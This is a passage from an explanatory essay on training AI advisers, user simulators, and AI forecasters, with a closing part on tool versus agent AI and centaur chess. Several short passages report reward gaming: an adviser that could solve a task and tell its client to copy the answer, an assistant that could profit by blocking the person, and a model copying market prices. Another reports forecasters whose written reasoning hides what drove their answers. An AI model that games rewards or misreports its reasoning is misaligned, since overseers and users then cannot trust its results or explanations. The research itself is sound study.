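An assistant that scores better with a simulated user may be no more useful to a real one. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained copies of a small assistant in the same way, changing only the simulator. One simulator was a language model instructed to act like a user. Another was trained to imitate users from WildChat, a large collection of real conversations with chatbots.

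Training with the role-playing simulator raised the assistant's average score with that simulator from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. But people who compared its replies with the untrained assistant's during writing tasks preferred it only 50.6% of the time, which is no better than chance. The assistant trained with the imitator won 58.1% of its comparisons with the untrained one. In all, 283 people took part.

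The likely reason is that role-playing models are too easy to help. They write clear, cooperative messages, while real users leave things out and phrase requests confusingly. Using a larger role-playing model did not produce a significantly better assistant, but using a larger imitator did. The choice of simulator made no significant difference in mathematics or coding, and mattered most for open-ended work such as creative writing, which lacks an automatic check.

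CollabLLM also used a role-playing simulator, yet its users were more satisfied. Several differences between the experiments could explain this. CollabLLM's reward compared results with a target, while Suh and colleagues relied on judge models, and CollabLLM's participants rated whole sessions instead of choosing between two replies at each turn. Role-playing simulators may sometimes be good enough, but a developer can't tell from the simulated score whether a particular one is.

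*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) directly compared 31 simulators, each using a different model, with 451 people who played customers in the same 165 airline and shopping tasks. On a 100-point index of similarity to people, the best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. The simulators tended to give all their information at once, and when the agent made a mistake, they changed course instead of objecting. They also rated the agent too generously. More capable models were not reliably more realistic.

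UserLM-8B, which was trained on the users' side of WildChat, scored only 62.0 on this index, although Suh and colleagues trained their best assistant with a simulator of the same kind. Training on general conversations may not have prepared it to play an airline customer. Or a simulator may be useful for training even if it doesn't closely resemble people on these measures.

Simulated users can give a wrong estimate of how well an agent will do with real people, and the errors are larger for some groups than for others. In *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), changing only the simulator moved the same agent's success rate from 67% to 76%. With real American users, the agent succeeded 31% of the time on tasks it had always failed in simulation, and only 39% of the time on tasks where its simulated success rate was 60%. The average gap between simulated and real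 success was 11.7 percentage points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English, whom the agent also served worse. A developer who trained on these simulators might not notice that disparity.

These comparisons all concern the conversation, but an adviser also needs to know what people do afterward. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) had people discuss a real-money donation with a chatbot, with another person, or not at all. Participants found the chatbot more convincing, trustworthy and sycophantic than the human advisers, but donation decisions did not differ between the groups. A simulator could therefore reproduce people's opinion of the advice perfectly and still mispredict their decisions.

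### Assistance games and AssistanceZero

An assistance game treats the problem of finding out what someone wants as part of the task. A person and an assistant act in the same environment and share a goal, but only the person knows what it is. Training looks for the assistant with the highest expected value of

$$J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{t-1} R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; \theta)\Big]$$

where *s<sub>t</sub>* is the state of the environment, *a<sup>H</sup><sub>t</sub>* and *a<sup>R</sup><sub>t</sub>* are the actions of the person and the assistant, and *θ* is the goal. The assistant has to infer *θ* from what the person does. Flattery gains it nothing by itself, because the reward depends on the goal and not on the person's approval.

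Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, built such a game in Minecraft, where players build things out of blocks. The person sees the outline of a house, and the assistant has to help build it without seeing the outline. There are more than 10<sup>400</sup> possible houses. Placing a correct block earns 1 and a wrong one earns −1, so a block with probability *p* of being correct has an average reward of

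$$p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$$

A block considered alone is worth placing only if *p* is above 50%. The assistant may also do better by waiting, since the person's next block can show where a wall is going.

PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, taught the assistant to do almost nothing. Most of the assistant's early guesses were wrong, and the shared reward also depended on the person's actions, which the assistant controlled only indirectly. Even with various changes, the assistant built at most 7% of the house. One change rewarded it only for the blocks it placed itself. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous, because an assistant could then gain by keeping the person from building.

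The paper's own method, AssistanceZero, separates prediction from action. A neural network predicts the hidden house and the person's next move, and a search procedure uses these predictions to compare possible sequences of actions. In simulation, this assistant built 27% of the house and reduced the simulated person's building actions from 200 to 158.

Here too, the simulated person had to behave like a real one. Laidlaw and colleagues tried eight versions of the simulated person. Those that built as efficiently as they could were much faster than real people and poor at predicting what real people would do. Assistants trained with them did worst. The best versions combined planning with imitation of five people, recorded in just 18 building sessions.

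Sixteen people then built houses with different assistants. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when they built alone. If it made the walls too high and the person removed one block, it could work out the right height and remove the other extra blocks.

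Laidlaw and colleagues suggest using the same approach for chatbots, with messages as the actions and a language model playing a person with a hidden task. Like CollabLLM, this would depend on a good user simulator. It would also need a definite goal for each simulated person. Someone weighing a job offer has no such goal, and may be asking for help in forming one.

### Empowerment

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, avoid specifying the goal at all. They aim to increase a person's empowerment, which is roughly how much the person's actions affect what happens next. For a programmer, they measure it as

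$$I(\text{next token the person writes};\ \text{future text} \mid \text{text so far})$$

*I* is mutual information, the amount that knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The choice of a method reveals much more about the rest of a program than a closing bracket does. An assistant can therefore help by writing the predictable parts and stopping where the programmer has a real decision to make.

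To train a coding assistant, Ellis and colleagues cut existing programs at random points and had a language model estimate the probability of the text that followed. They kept the longest stretch whose probability stayed above a threshold. If the next four tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.05, the probability of the whole stretch falls from 0.9 to 0.72, 0.65 and then 0.03. With a threshold of 0.06, the assistant learns to write the first three tokens and stop. It learns by imitation rather than reinforcement learning, so nobody has to score its output.

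In a study with 18 programmers, 78% preferred this assistant to an untrained one limited to short suggestions. It made about 208 suggestions per person, compared with 333 from the untrained assistant, and programmers accepted 8.1% of them rather than 6.2%. They accepted fewer suggestions in total, about 17 compared with 21, but deleted less of the accepted code. Cursor got a similar improvement in its code completion by learning from users' reactions, whereas Ellis and colleagues used no user reactions.

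The method leaves decisions to the person but does not improve them. An assistant that stops at every important choice leaves the programmer to make that choice alone. With a job offer, it could fill in the forms but could not help the person decide whether to accept.

### Advisers with AI clients

Two papers from October 2026 train advisers for AI agents. In *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (Polezhaev, Liskavets and colleagues, 2026), the agent stays fixed while the adviser learns. The training system stops the agent at a random step in a task, and the adviser writes 16 pieces of advice. The system then restores the agent to that step 16 times, adds a different piece of advice each time, and lets the agent finish. Each piece of advice gets a reward of 1 if the agent succeeds and 0 if it fails. Training then compares the 16 rewards much as GRPO compares attempts at fixing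 a bug.

Polezhaev and colleagues trained a small adviser this way on questions that require combining facts from several passages. They trained it only with the smallest client, Qwen3-4B. The table gives the percentage of questions that each of four clients answered correctly.

| Client | No adviser | Untrained adviser | Trained adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 21.6 | 23.3 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 28.4 | 34.8 | 41.6 |
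| Qwen3.8-27B | 46.6 | 45.3 | 55.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 38.6 | 34.4 | 51.0 |

The untrained adviser made the two best clients worse, but the trained one improved all four. A version trained on Wikipedia searches also helped with a different task, raising Qwen3.8-27B's success rate at simulated retail customer service from 50% to 58%. But the version in the table lowered the same client's score on a difficult web-search test from 49% to 45%.

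The best advice depended on the recipient, as it did with the two Kenyan shopkeepers. On the web-search test, the small client did best when advised to look for specific evidence, and the larger one did best when advised to answer with what it had already found. The clients chose when to ask for help, so this pattern may partly reflect the situations in which they asked.

Comparing pieces of advice with each other can reward bad advice. Suppose an agent would succeed 60% of the time alone, 40% of the time with advice A and 20% with advice B. Training makes A more likely because it is better than B, even though silence would have been better than both. To address this, Polezhaev and colleagues tried running the agent from the same moment with and without each piece of advice and rewarding the difference:

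$$r = R(\text{with advice}) - R(\text{without advice})$$

This is uplift, measured separately for each piece of advice. It seemed to speed up early learning, but the test was too small to be sure. The main experiments omitted it because it required extra runs.

Koyluoglu (2026), in *Hindsight Structured Advice Distillation*, uses the same comparison to evaluate an adviser and to choose which version to keep. For *n* questions, the average improvement is

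$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[R(x_i, \text{with advice}) - R(x_i, \text{without advice})\big]$$

where *x<sub>i</sub>* is a question and *R* is the score of the client's answer. Koyluoglu works at Samaya AI, and the main client was the company's own financial research agent.

The training differs from that of Polezhaev and colleagues. The client first answers each practice question with several strategies, such as using only structured data sources. A stronger model uses the grades to write the advice that would have helped most, choosing from a fixed list so that it can't give away the answer. A small adviser then learns by imitation to produce this advice from the question alone.

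On 220 financial questions written by experts, the adviser raised the share of grading criteria that the agent met from 52.9% to 56.6%. The cost per question rose from $0.93 to $1.14, compared with $1.81 for the agent's own high-effort setting. On a simulated shopping site, a weaker agent's rate of perfect purchases rose from 3.8% to 23.2%. Much of the useful advice there was very simple, such as telling the agent to click the size the customer had requested.

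### Copying the client

Credit assignment is much easier with an AI client, because a computer can rerun the same situation with and without the advice. The client doesn't drop out of the study, and its record shows everything it did with the advice. Asking the same questions in both runs also prevents the effect of easy questions from being mistaken for the effect of good advice.

Chance still affects the results, since an agent may take a different path each time. If advice raises the success rate from 50% to 60%, an ordinary comparison needs about 384 runs with the advice and 384 without it to detect the effect with 80% power. If each run takes about four minutes and costs about a dollar, as with the Samaya agent, 128 copies working in parallel could finish in 24 minutes for less than $800. The trial of business advice described earlier would need 3,140 people and two months.

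Copying the client solves the attribution problem, but someone still has to decide what counts as success. Both papers use tasks with known answers, graded criteria or another automatic score.

Polezhaev and colleagues also point out that on a one-step problem, the adviser can earn the highest reward by solving it and telling the client to copy the answer. With a human client, this could do the same harm as the ready-made answers did in the fractions experiment.

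### Advice that helps people and machines

*Language and Experience* (Colas, Mills and colleagues, 2025) compared how well advice works on machines and on people, using ten simple video games whose rules players had to discover. The 120 human players learned alone or with advice from an earlier human or computer player. The computer player maintained several theories of how a game worked, tested them by playing, and used a language model to read and write advice.

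The table shows how much advice improved learning, on a scale where 0 is the worst possible result and 1 is the best.

| Learner | Human advice, compared with none | Computer advice, compared with none | Computer advice, compared with human advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | +0.12 | +0.15 | +0.035 (could be chance) |
| Computer player | +0.04 | +0.088 | +0.052 |

People gained at least as much from the computer's advice as the computer player did, but they did not clearly gain more from it than from another person's advice. The computer player learned significantly more from computer-written advice than from human advice, probably because human advice included analogies (such as comparing an orange square to the Terminator), encouragement and general strategies that it couldn't use well.

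This is encouraging for advisers trained on machines, but the computer's advice mostly described the rules of a game, and nobody had trained the computer to produce good results. The evidence is also weak on whether a machine could pick out the advice that helps people most. Human-written messages that helped people more also tended to help the computer player more, but the correlation was only 0.17. The true correlation may be higher, because each message went to one person and the results were noisy.

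### If machines are cheaper to advise

Koyluoglu's main experiment ran four strategies on 1,819 practice questions, for a total of about 7,300 runs costing roughly $7,000. CollabLLM's participants earned $10 per conversation, so the same number of conversations with people would cost about $73,000. A large company could afford that, but it would still have to wait to see how a career decision turned out.

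The advice that is easiest to train may therefore improve autonomous agents before it improves people's decisions. An adviser and an AI client can finish a task without a person, so together they amount to an autonomous agent. Polezhaev and colleagues trained a client until it stopped improving, at 49.7%, and then trained an adviser for it, which raised its score to 63.6%.

People could still benefit if the same adviser worked for them, but both October papers tested only AI clients. Advice that suits an AI may be too long or too literal for a person, and people often ignore good advice, as the Kenyan clinicians did. A developer could train an adviser cheaply on AI clients, then adjust it with a smaller amount of human data. Suh and colleagues needed only 283 people to find that one of their assistants had not improved, though they tested writing help, which people could judge immediately.

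## Forecasting trained on questions that have already been resolved

AI forecasters have improved quickly, even though forecasting seems poorly suited to reinforcement learning because outcomes arrive late and a single one is weak evidence of a forecast's quality. In mid-2025, a team of ten leading AI forecasters still lost clearly to professional human forecasters. By the summer of 2026, the difference was too small to detect.

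Training on future events would mean waiting at least weeks for a useful signal, as *OpenForecaster*, a post about a project that trains on past events, points out. Developers can avoid the wait by using events that have already happened but that the model doesn't know about. A language model's knowledge stops at about the date of its latest training text. A developer picks an event from after that date, hides everything published after a chosen day, asks the model for a probability and scores the answer immediately. The model can forecast the same event hundreds of times from the same starting point, which satisfies Karpathy's three conditions for practice.

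### How to score a probability

A single outcome can't show whether a forecast of 70% was right, so the reward has to favor good forecasts on average. The usual choice is the Brier score, (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the event's true probability is *q*, the expected score is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = q(1-q) + (p-q)^2$$

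The first term on the right is uncertainty that no forecaster can avoid. The second is a penalty for reporting anything other than *q*. When the true probability is 0.7, a forecaster who reports 0.7 has an expected loss of 0.21. Reporting 0.5 raises the loss to 0.25, and reporting 1.0 raises it to 0.30. Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if, as here, a forecaster does best on average by reporting its true belief.

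Rewarding a model only for correct guesses does not discourage overconfidence. If one outcome has a 70% chance and a correct guess earns one point, a model that names that outcome earns 0.7 on average whether it claims to be 51% or 100% sure. Rewarding the model with the probability it gave to the actual outcome would be worse, because it would earn an average of 0.58 by honestly reporting 70% (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3) but 0.70 by claiming to be certain.

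### Training on old news and tomorrow's news

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, used AI to turn old news into a training set called OpenForesight. One model wrote about 745,000 questions from 248,000 articles, and another discarded or repaired the bad ones, leaving 52,183. A typical question of this kind is who will become Ukraine's prime minister by 17 July 2025. The model being trained gives a name and a probability *q* that the name is correct. Its reward is

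$$R = \begin{cases} 1 + \big[1-(1-q)^2\big] & \text{if the answer is correct} \\ -q^2 & \text{if it is wrong} \end{cases}$$

The part in square brackets and the penalty for a wrong answer are a version of the Brier score. The extra 1 is meant to encourage guessing on hard questions. If the model's best guess has a 10% chance of being right and the model states that confidence, the Brier part alone gives it an average reward of 0.01, barely more than the 0 for answering "Unknown" with zero confidence. The extra 1 raises that average to 0.11.

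A model trained on the Brier part of the reward alone answered "Unknown" about 40% of the time, compared with about 4% for one trained on the full reward. A model rewarded only for correct answers became so overconfident that its Brier-based score fell below zero, worse than if it had reported zero confidence in every answer.

With the full reward, a model with 8 billion parameters achieved a better Brier score than GPT-OSS-120B, which is about 15 times its size, on 302 questions about events from May to August 2025. The training also improved the model's calibration beyond forecasting, on science and general-knowledge tests, though these questions also had known answers.

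*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that trains models on real future events but waits only a day for the outcomes. At eight each evening, the system gives a model 500 questions about the following day, such as whether the high in Dallas will be 84–85°F. The model searches the web and gives probabilities, and the system stores its work. The next evening, the system looks up the outcomes, calculates the rewards using the Brier score and updates the model. Over eight days, three small models generally improved in accuracy, Brier score and calibration.

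Training on questions about the next day prevents answers from leaking, but it allows only one round of learning a day. About 36% of the questions also had no available answer when the system checked, so it discarded them, including any about postponed or canceled events.

OpenForesight supplies the model with news articles, so the model doesn't learn to find its own. *ALPHABET* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained an agent to do its own research and forecast each event on several dates. On each date, the agent could search only the articles published by then. The 1,028 events all came from the prediction market Polymarket and provided 3,965 forecasting tasks. The eventual outcome of each event determined the reward for every forecast about it.

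Many of these questions had more than two possible answers, so Ye and colleagues added up the squared errors for all the options. Giving every option the same probability scored 0.771 on their main test. The original model, GLM-4.5-Air, scored 0.731, and training improved that to 0.626. A version trained on only one date per event scored 0.668. Training on several dates per event helped most with forecasts made over two weeks ahead.

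Ye and colleagues also separated finding evidence from interpreting it. They gave the same readers the articles the agent found before training and those it found after. The readers' scores were 0.011 to 0.016 better with the articles found after training. When the trained and untrained models read the same articles, the trained one did about 0.06 better. Most of the improvement therefore came from turning evidence into probabilities. Some of it didn't depend on evidence, since the trained model also did 0.035 better with no articles.

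### Choosing the training formula

Even a proper scoring rule can produce overconfidence if the training method distorts it. GRPO, the method used for the calendar bug, divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. With forecasts, that standard deviation depends on what happened. Suppose an event has a 70% chance and the model's attempts all fall close to 70%. If the event happens, small differences between the attempts change the Brier score only a little. If it doesn't, the same differences change the score 0.7/0.3 times as much. Dividing by the standard deviation removes this difference, which makes the likelier outcome count for too much. By the formula that Ye and colleagues derive, training then pushes the model toward

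$$\frac{0.7/0.3}{0.7/0.3 + 0.3/0.7} \approx 0.84$$

instead of 0.70. In their experiments, keeping the division made the probabilities too extreme but hardly changed how often the model's top choice was correct. They left the division out of the main training, as Chandak and colleagues had.

Different proper scoring rules can also produce different forecasters. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (August 2026) trained copies of GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 yes-or-no questions using five rules. One was the logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes much more severely than the Brier score. If an event happens, lowering the forecast from 10% to 1% raises the Brier loss from 0.81 to 0.98 but doubles the logarithmic loss, from 2.3 to 4.6.

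| Rule used in training | Brier score | Average calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.186 | 11.0 points |
| Brier | 0.165 | 5.7 points |
| Logarithmic | 0.165 | 4.3 points |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 5.4 points |
| Beta(2,8), with more weight on low probabilities | 0.168 | 4.5 points |
| Beta(8,8), with more weight near 50% | 0.173 | 9.5 points |

All five rules helped. For comparison, 28.5% of the test questions resolved yes, so a forecaster who always said 28.5% would have been perfectly calibrated on average and scored 0.204. Besides being calibrated, a useful forecaster must therefore tell likely events from unlikely ones.

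The models trained on the Brier and logarithmic rules had almost the same overall score. The Brier-trained model drew more information from the evidence, but the logarithmic-trained model's forecasts had less random error. Someone who acts on a single forecast may therefore prefer the logarithmic-trained model, though averaging many forecasts can remove much of the random error anyway. Turtel and colleagues trained most versions only once, so small differences in the table may be due to chance. When they trained the Brier and logarithmic versions three times each, the two still differed in information and random error.

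### AI forecasters against people

The forecasting site Metaculus runs tournaments between AI forecasters, or bots, and people it calls Pros, whom it chooses for their records on the site. It combines the ten best bots into one team and ten Pros into another. For a yes-or-no question, the bots' score against the Pros is

$$100 \times \ln\!\left(\frac{\text{probability the bots gave to the actual outcome}}{\text{probability the Pros gave to it}}\right)$$

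A score of 0 means the teams did equally well. Metaculus picks the bot team using questions that the Pros don't answer, so a bot can't get onto the team through luck on the questions both teams answer.

| Season | Bots' average score against the Pros | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
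| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | Not significantly different from 0 (*p* = 0.935) |

On yes-or-no questions, a score of −20.03 would mean that the bots typically gave the actual outcome 18% less probability than the Pros did. At −0.26, the difference is less than 1%. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the further improvement between spring and summer could easily be chance. Individually, four of the ten Pros still beat every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so adding more bots doesn't help.

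ForecastBench, another benchmark, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions taken from prediction markets and similar sites. AI had already caught up with superforecasters in May on questions generated from data such as share prices. However, the superforecasters had last made predictions for the benchmark in 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment for the different questions they answered. This adjustment becomes less reliable with time.

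Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the result. Good Judgment has a stake in the answer because it sells forecasts by human superforecasters, but its objections are specific. Some "market" questions, such as whether July 2026 will be the warmest July on record, depend on data that a computer can look up. These questions are also unlike the new political situations and emerging risks that its clients ask about. And a system that can see the market's price can score well by copying it. The older model GPT-4.5 seems to have done this, since its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market's. The Metaculus comparison is stronger on this point because Metaculus hid the Pros' forecasts from the bots.

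### Where the improvement came from

Training on outcomes clearly works in experiments, but it probably explains only a small part of the bots' progress in tournaments. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*, written with a company that builds AI forecasters, says that the most successful tournament method so far combines an off-the-shelf model with software that gathers relevant information. To the company's knowledge, nobody had explicitly trained those models to forecast.

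Metaculus's results from spring 2026 support the same conclusion. It surveyed the bots' makers, and among those who replied and didn't work for Metaculus, the ten highest-placed had all used GPT-5.2 or a later OpenAI model. Metaculus also ran eight models with both standard and high reasoning effort, using the same instructions, and all eight scored higher with high effort. GPT-5.1's average score against other bots rose from 4.6 to 11.3.

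Scaffolding also became more important. This is the software that has a model search for evidence, make several forecasts and combine them. Metaculus enters simple bots that do one search and follow a single set of instructions. The best of these placed 2nd of 96 in the second quarter of 2025, 14th of 134 that fall and 18th of 173 the next spring. After the fall tournament, Metaculus concluded from its survey of bot makers that scaffolding makes a much larger difference once everyone uses the leading models.

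Nobody has measured how much each of these causes contributed to the tournament gains, but Ye and colleagues compared all three on their main test, where lower scores are better. GLM-4.5-Air started at 0.731. An elaborate scaffold lowered its score to 0.671, and outcome training lowered it to 0.626. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger general model using the same tools as the trained agent, scored 0.624, so outcome training improved the score about as much as switching to a much better model. Even so, Polymarket's traders typically gave the actual outcome about 1.5 times as much probability as the trained agent did.

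The source of the forecasting gains matters as much as their size for the argument about agents and judgment-support tools. Training on resolved questions shows that forecasting, which is one part of judgment, has a fast reward after all. If general models improved without such training, that would be evidence that skills learned mainly from other tasks carry over to forecasting. This second conclusion is less certain because companies don't disclose everything they train on, and at least one group of leading ForecastBench entries used some specially trained models.

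Better judgment may also explain less of the gains than it seems to. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, argues that people often use judgment in place of analysis that would take them too long. An AI system can do that analysis. For one question, Preseen's agent read Ethiopian election results in Amharic, and for another it followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travel plans. AI could therefore match good forecasters even if its judgment remained worse than theirs.

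### What past questions can't teach

It is difficult to keep the answers to resolved questions hidden from a model. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, distinguish two kinds of leak. In one, the evidence contains information from after the forecast date, for example because a newspaper updated an old article. In the other, the model read about the outcome during its original training. The questions themselves can also contain the answer, as did more than 40% of those that Chandak and colleagues had selected, although they had told the model that wrote them to avoid this. Training on such questions made the forecasting model worse at real forecasting, probably because it learned to look for the answer in the question.

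Rewriting or removing questions fixed these leaks, but subtler ones are harder to eliminate. A question about who will become prime minister by 17 July suggests that somebody will, and a model can learn that events in such questions tend to happen.

The outcomes of many past questions also share a cause. One surprising election result can settle dozens of questions about ministers, tariffs and share prices, and a forecaster who expected it will score well on all of them. If a forecaster's scores on 100 such questions have a correlation of 0.1 with each other, their average is only about as reliable as the average of nine independent scores. Metaculus gives less weight to some related questions for this reason. In training, a model may learn the peculiarities of one or two years of history, such as a run of defeats for governing parties, and treat them as general rules.

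Long-term forecasts are a more serious problem, because the event must have happened after the model's knowledge ends. A model whose knowledge stops in January 2026 has less than a year of usable events by December. Training a model to forecast ten years ahead in the same way would require one that knew nothing after 2016. Turtel and colleagues used questions about events 7 to 90 days ahead in their experiment, and FutureWorld uses questions about events one day ahead. Skill at three-month forecasts might carry over to ten-year forecasts, but testing this would take ten years.

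One partial check on long-term forecasts is whether they contradict each other. For example, the chance that two things both happen by 2028 can't exceed the chance that the first one does. After training on OpenForesight, a model's forecasts for dates up to 2028 did 44% better on one measure of such contradictions and 19% better on another, though consistent forecasts can still be wrong.

Waiting longer would not resolve questions about the option someone didn't choose. Suppose two forecasters agree about how a job would go for a woman but disagree about what would happen if she declined it. If she takes the job, they will get the same score.

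Training on many people's decisions has the same selection problem as learning from saved conversations about advice. Suppose 80% of confident people and 40% of unsure people are later satisfied, whether or not they accept a job offer. If three-quarters of those who accept are confident, 70% of them will be satisfied (0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 40%). If only a quarter of those who decline are confident, 50% of them will be. A model without data on people's confidence will get the best possible Brier score by forecasting 70% for those who accept and 50% for those who decline. Its forecasts would be perfectly calibrated, but anyone who compared them would conclude that accepting a job raises the chance of satisfaction by 20 percentage points, when it makes no difference.

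A randomized trial would remove this difference, but few people would let a researcher assign them a job at random. Forecasts can also change the events they predict, a problem that Xu and colleagues list for future research. If a shopkeeper hears that her business has an 80% chance of failing and saves it by cutting costs, the warning gets a poor Brier score.

### From a probability to a decision

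De Neufville points out that even with an excellent probability estimate, decision-makers need to know why something is likely, what would make it more or less likely, and what would happen if they did something else. They also have to decide how much risk to accept. A 70% chance that a new employer will survive five years might satisfy a person with savings but put off someone with a mortgage. Xu and colleagues note a similar gap in finance, where a forecasting competition showed that making accurate predictions is not the same as making profitable decisions.

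The reasons an AI forecaster writes out may not be the real reasons for its forecast. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, removed articles from the evidence given to a small model trained for forecasting. In 23% of the cases where this had a large effect on the forecast, the model's written reasoning didn't change to match. In a larger model from the same family, the answer and the confidence were mostly fixed before the reasoning began. When the researchers planted false evidence, however, the written reasoning failed to reflect its influence only 2.9% of the time. Turtel and colleagues rewarded only the final probability, and Chandak and colleagues left out longer written forecasts because it is unclear how to grade them. Neither approach directly rewards a model for explaining its forecast well.

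De Neufville hopes AI will make forecasting useful to far more people because it can answer detailed questions about many alternatives, which would take a team of human forecasters too long and cost too much. Someone with a job offer could ask about their likely income, hours and chances of promotion under each option.

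## Chess and prediction markets after machines matched the experts

A system that gives accurate probabilities can answer a person's questions or bet on the answers itself, so a good way to train judgment might improve people's decisions or produce machines that decide without them. Chess programs overtook the best players about twenty years ago, so there is a long record of what happened to the people who worked with them. AI forecasters caught up with the experts only this year, and some already trade on prediction markets.

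### From recommending to acting

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, proposed Google Maps as a model for safe AI. It scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver decides whether to take it. An agent would make the same calculation and then do the driving. Karnofsky expected that programmers could leave out that last step and still have an extraordinarily useful system.

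The essayist Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that such tools will lose to agents, partly because people are slow. If a person accounts for a share *h* of the time a decision takes, then speeding up everything else can help only so much:

$$\text{greatest possible speedup} = \frac{1}{h}$$

If a trading program spends half its time waiting for a person's approval, speeding up the program can at most double the overall speed. As the program improves, approval takes up a larger share of the total time, and it may be worth replacing the person even with something worse in other respects. Gwern adds that people mostly want results. A driver, for example, wants to arrive, and good directions are only a substitute for that.

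Gwern also expects agents to learn more, because they can choose what to look at, how long to think and what to try next. A robot arm that moves at random will almost never grip anything, so a record of its movements teaches a model almost nothing about gripping. An arm that can repeat and vary its best attempt will eventually succeed. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, first learned to predict human moves, but it became superhuman only by playing against itself. Gwern also offers a short proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, since an agent can always choose to do nothing except give advice. The proof assumes that the agent has enough experience to learn when not to act.

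The computer scientist Boaz Barak replied that agents and tools would specialize. Barak accepted that people would build useful agents, but thought that most of the intelligence would come from prediction on fixed data, which uses computing power very efficiently. By Barak's estimate, 99.9% of the computing for GPT-3.5 went into learning to predict text. A little further training then turned the result into a chatbot.

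Since reasoning models such as o1 and R1 arrived, both arguments have looked partly right. Reinforcement learning now teaches models how long to think and when to use other software, as Gwern's essay would suggest, and companies spend so much on it that the 99.9% figure looks out of date. But these models are still trained first to predict text, and Greenblatt thinks much of their taste comes from that stage. In a small test of the disagreement, Ye and colleagues' forecasting agent gained much more from learning to interpret evidence than from learning to search for it. If most of the intelligence comes from prediction, a company can put the same model into a tool or an agent, and the tool need not be less intelligent, though it would be slower if it had to wait for a person.

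### Human-computer teams in chess

In 1998, Garry Kasparov, then the world's top-rated player, arranged a match against Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in which both players could consult a chess program, or engine. Kasparov writes in *The Chess Master and the Computer* that the aim was the highest level of chess ever played. He had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier, but this match ended in a 3–3 draw. The engines seem to have cancelled much of Kasparov's advantage in calculation, though six games are little evidence.

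Freestyle chess went further by letting players use any computers, programs and human helpers. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) reports that two American amateurs, rated 1685 and 1398, won a major event using three computers and four engines. In the final, they beat a team of a grandmaster and a colleague rated over 2600. A player rated 1,000 points below an opponent would normally expect to score about 0.3% of the points, so the amateurs' success must have come from using the engines well. ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005) reports that the specially built Hydra machines didn't reach the quarter-finals.

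Two years later, a 32-processor computer playing alone came first in a qualifying tournament (Nickel, *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament*). It finished only sixth in the final, which a human-led team won. *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament* (Nickel, 2007) names the winners as Vasik Rajlich, who wrote the engine Rybka, and the chess master Iweta Rajlich.

Tournament results depend on luck and hardware, so the computer scientist Kenneth Regan analyzed the moves instead. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* uses a newer engine to judge 850 performances by freestyle players from 2005 to 2008 and 849 by computers alone. Freestyle players had 85 of the 100 performances that most often matched the newer engine's choice. But when Regan ranked the performances by average error size, freestyle players had slightly fewer than half of the best ones. Many of the computers'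 best results on that measure came from games with more time per move, which makes the comparison somewhat unfair to the freestyle players.

The best direct comparison comes from a 30-player tournament with $20,000 in prizes. Entrants could play as "centaurs", with a person choosing the moves, or let an engine play alone. *The Freestyle Battle 2014* (Nickel, 2014) gives the results of the 96 games between centaurs and engines in the first 18 rounds.

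| Centaur's color | Games | Won | Drawn | Lost | Centaurs' score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 54 | 20 | 30 | 4 | 65% |
| Black | 42 | 4 | 29 | 9 | 44% |

The centaurs had White, which moves first, more often than the engines did. With the two colors weighted equally, the centaurs scored about 54%, a lead that could be due to chance in 96 games. They did no better than even against one private engine that ran on especially powerful hardware.

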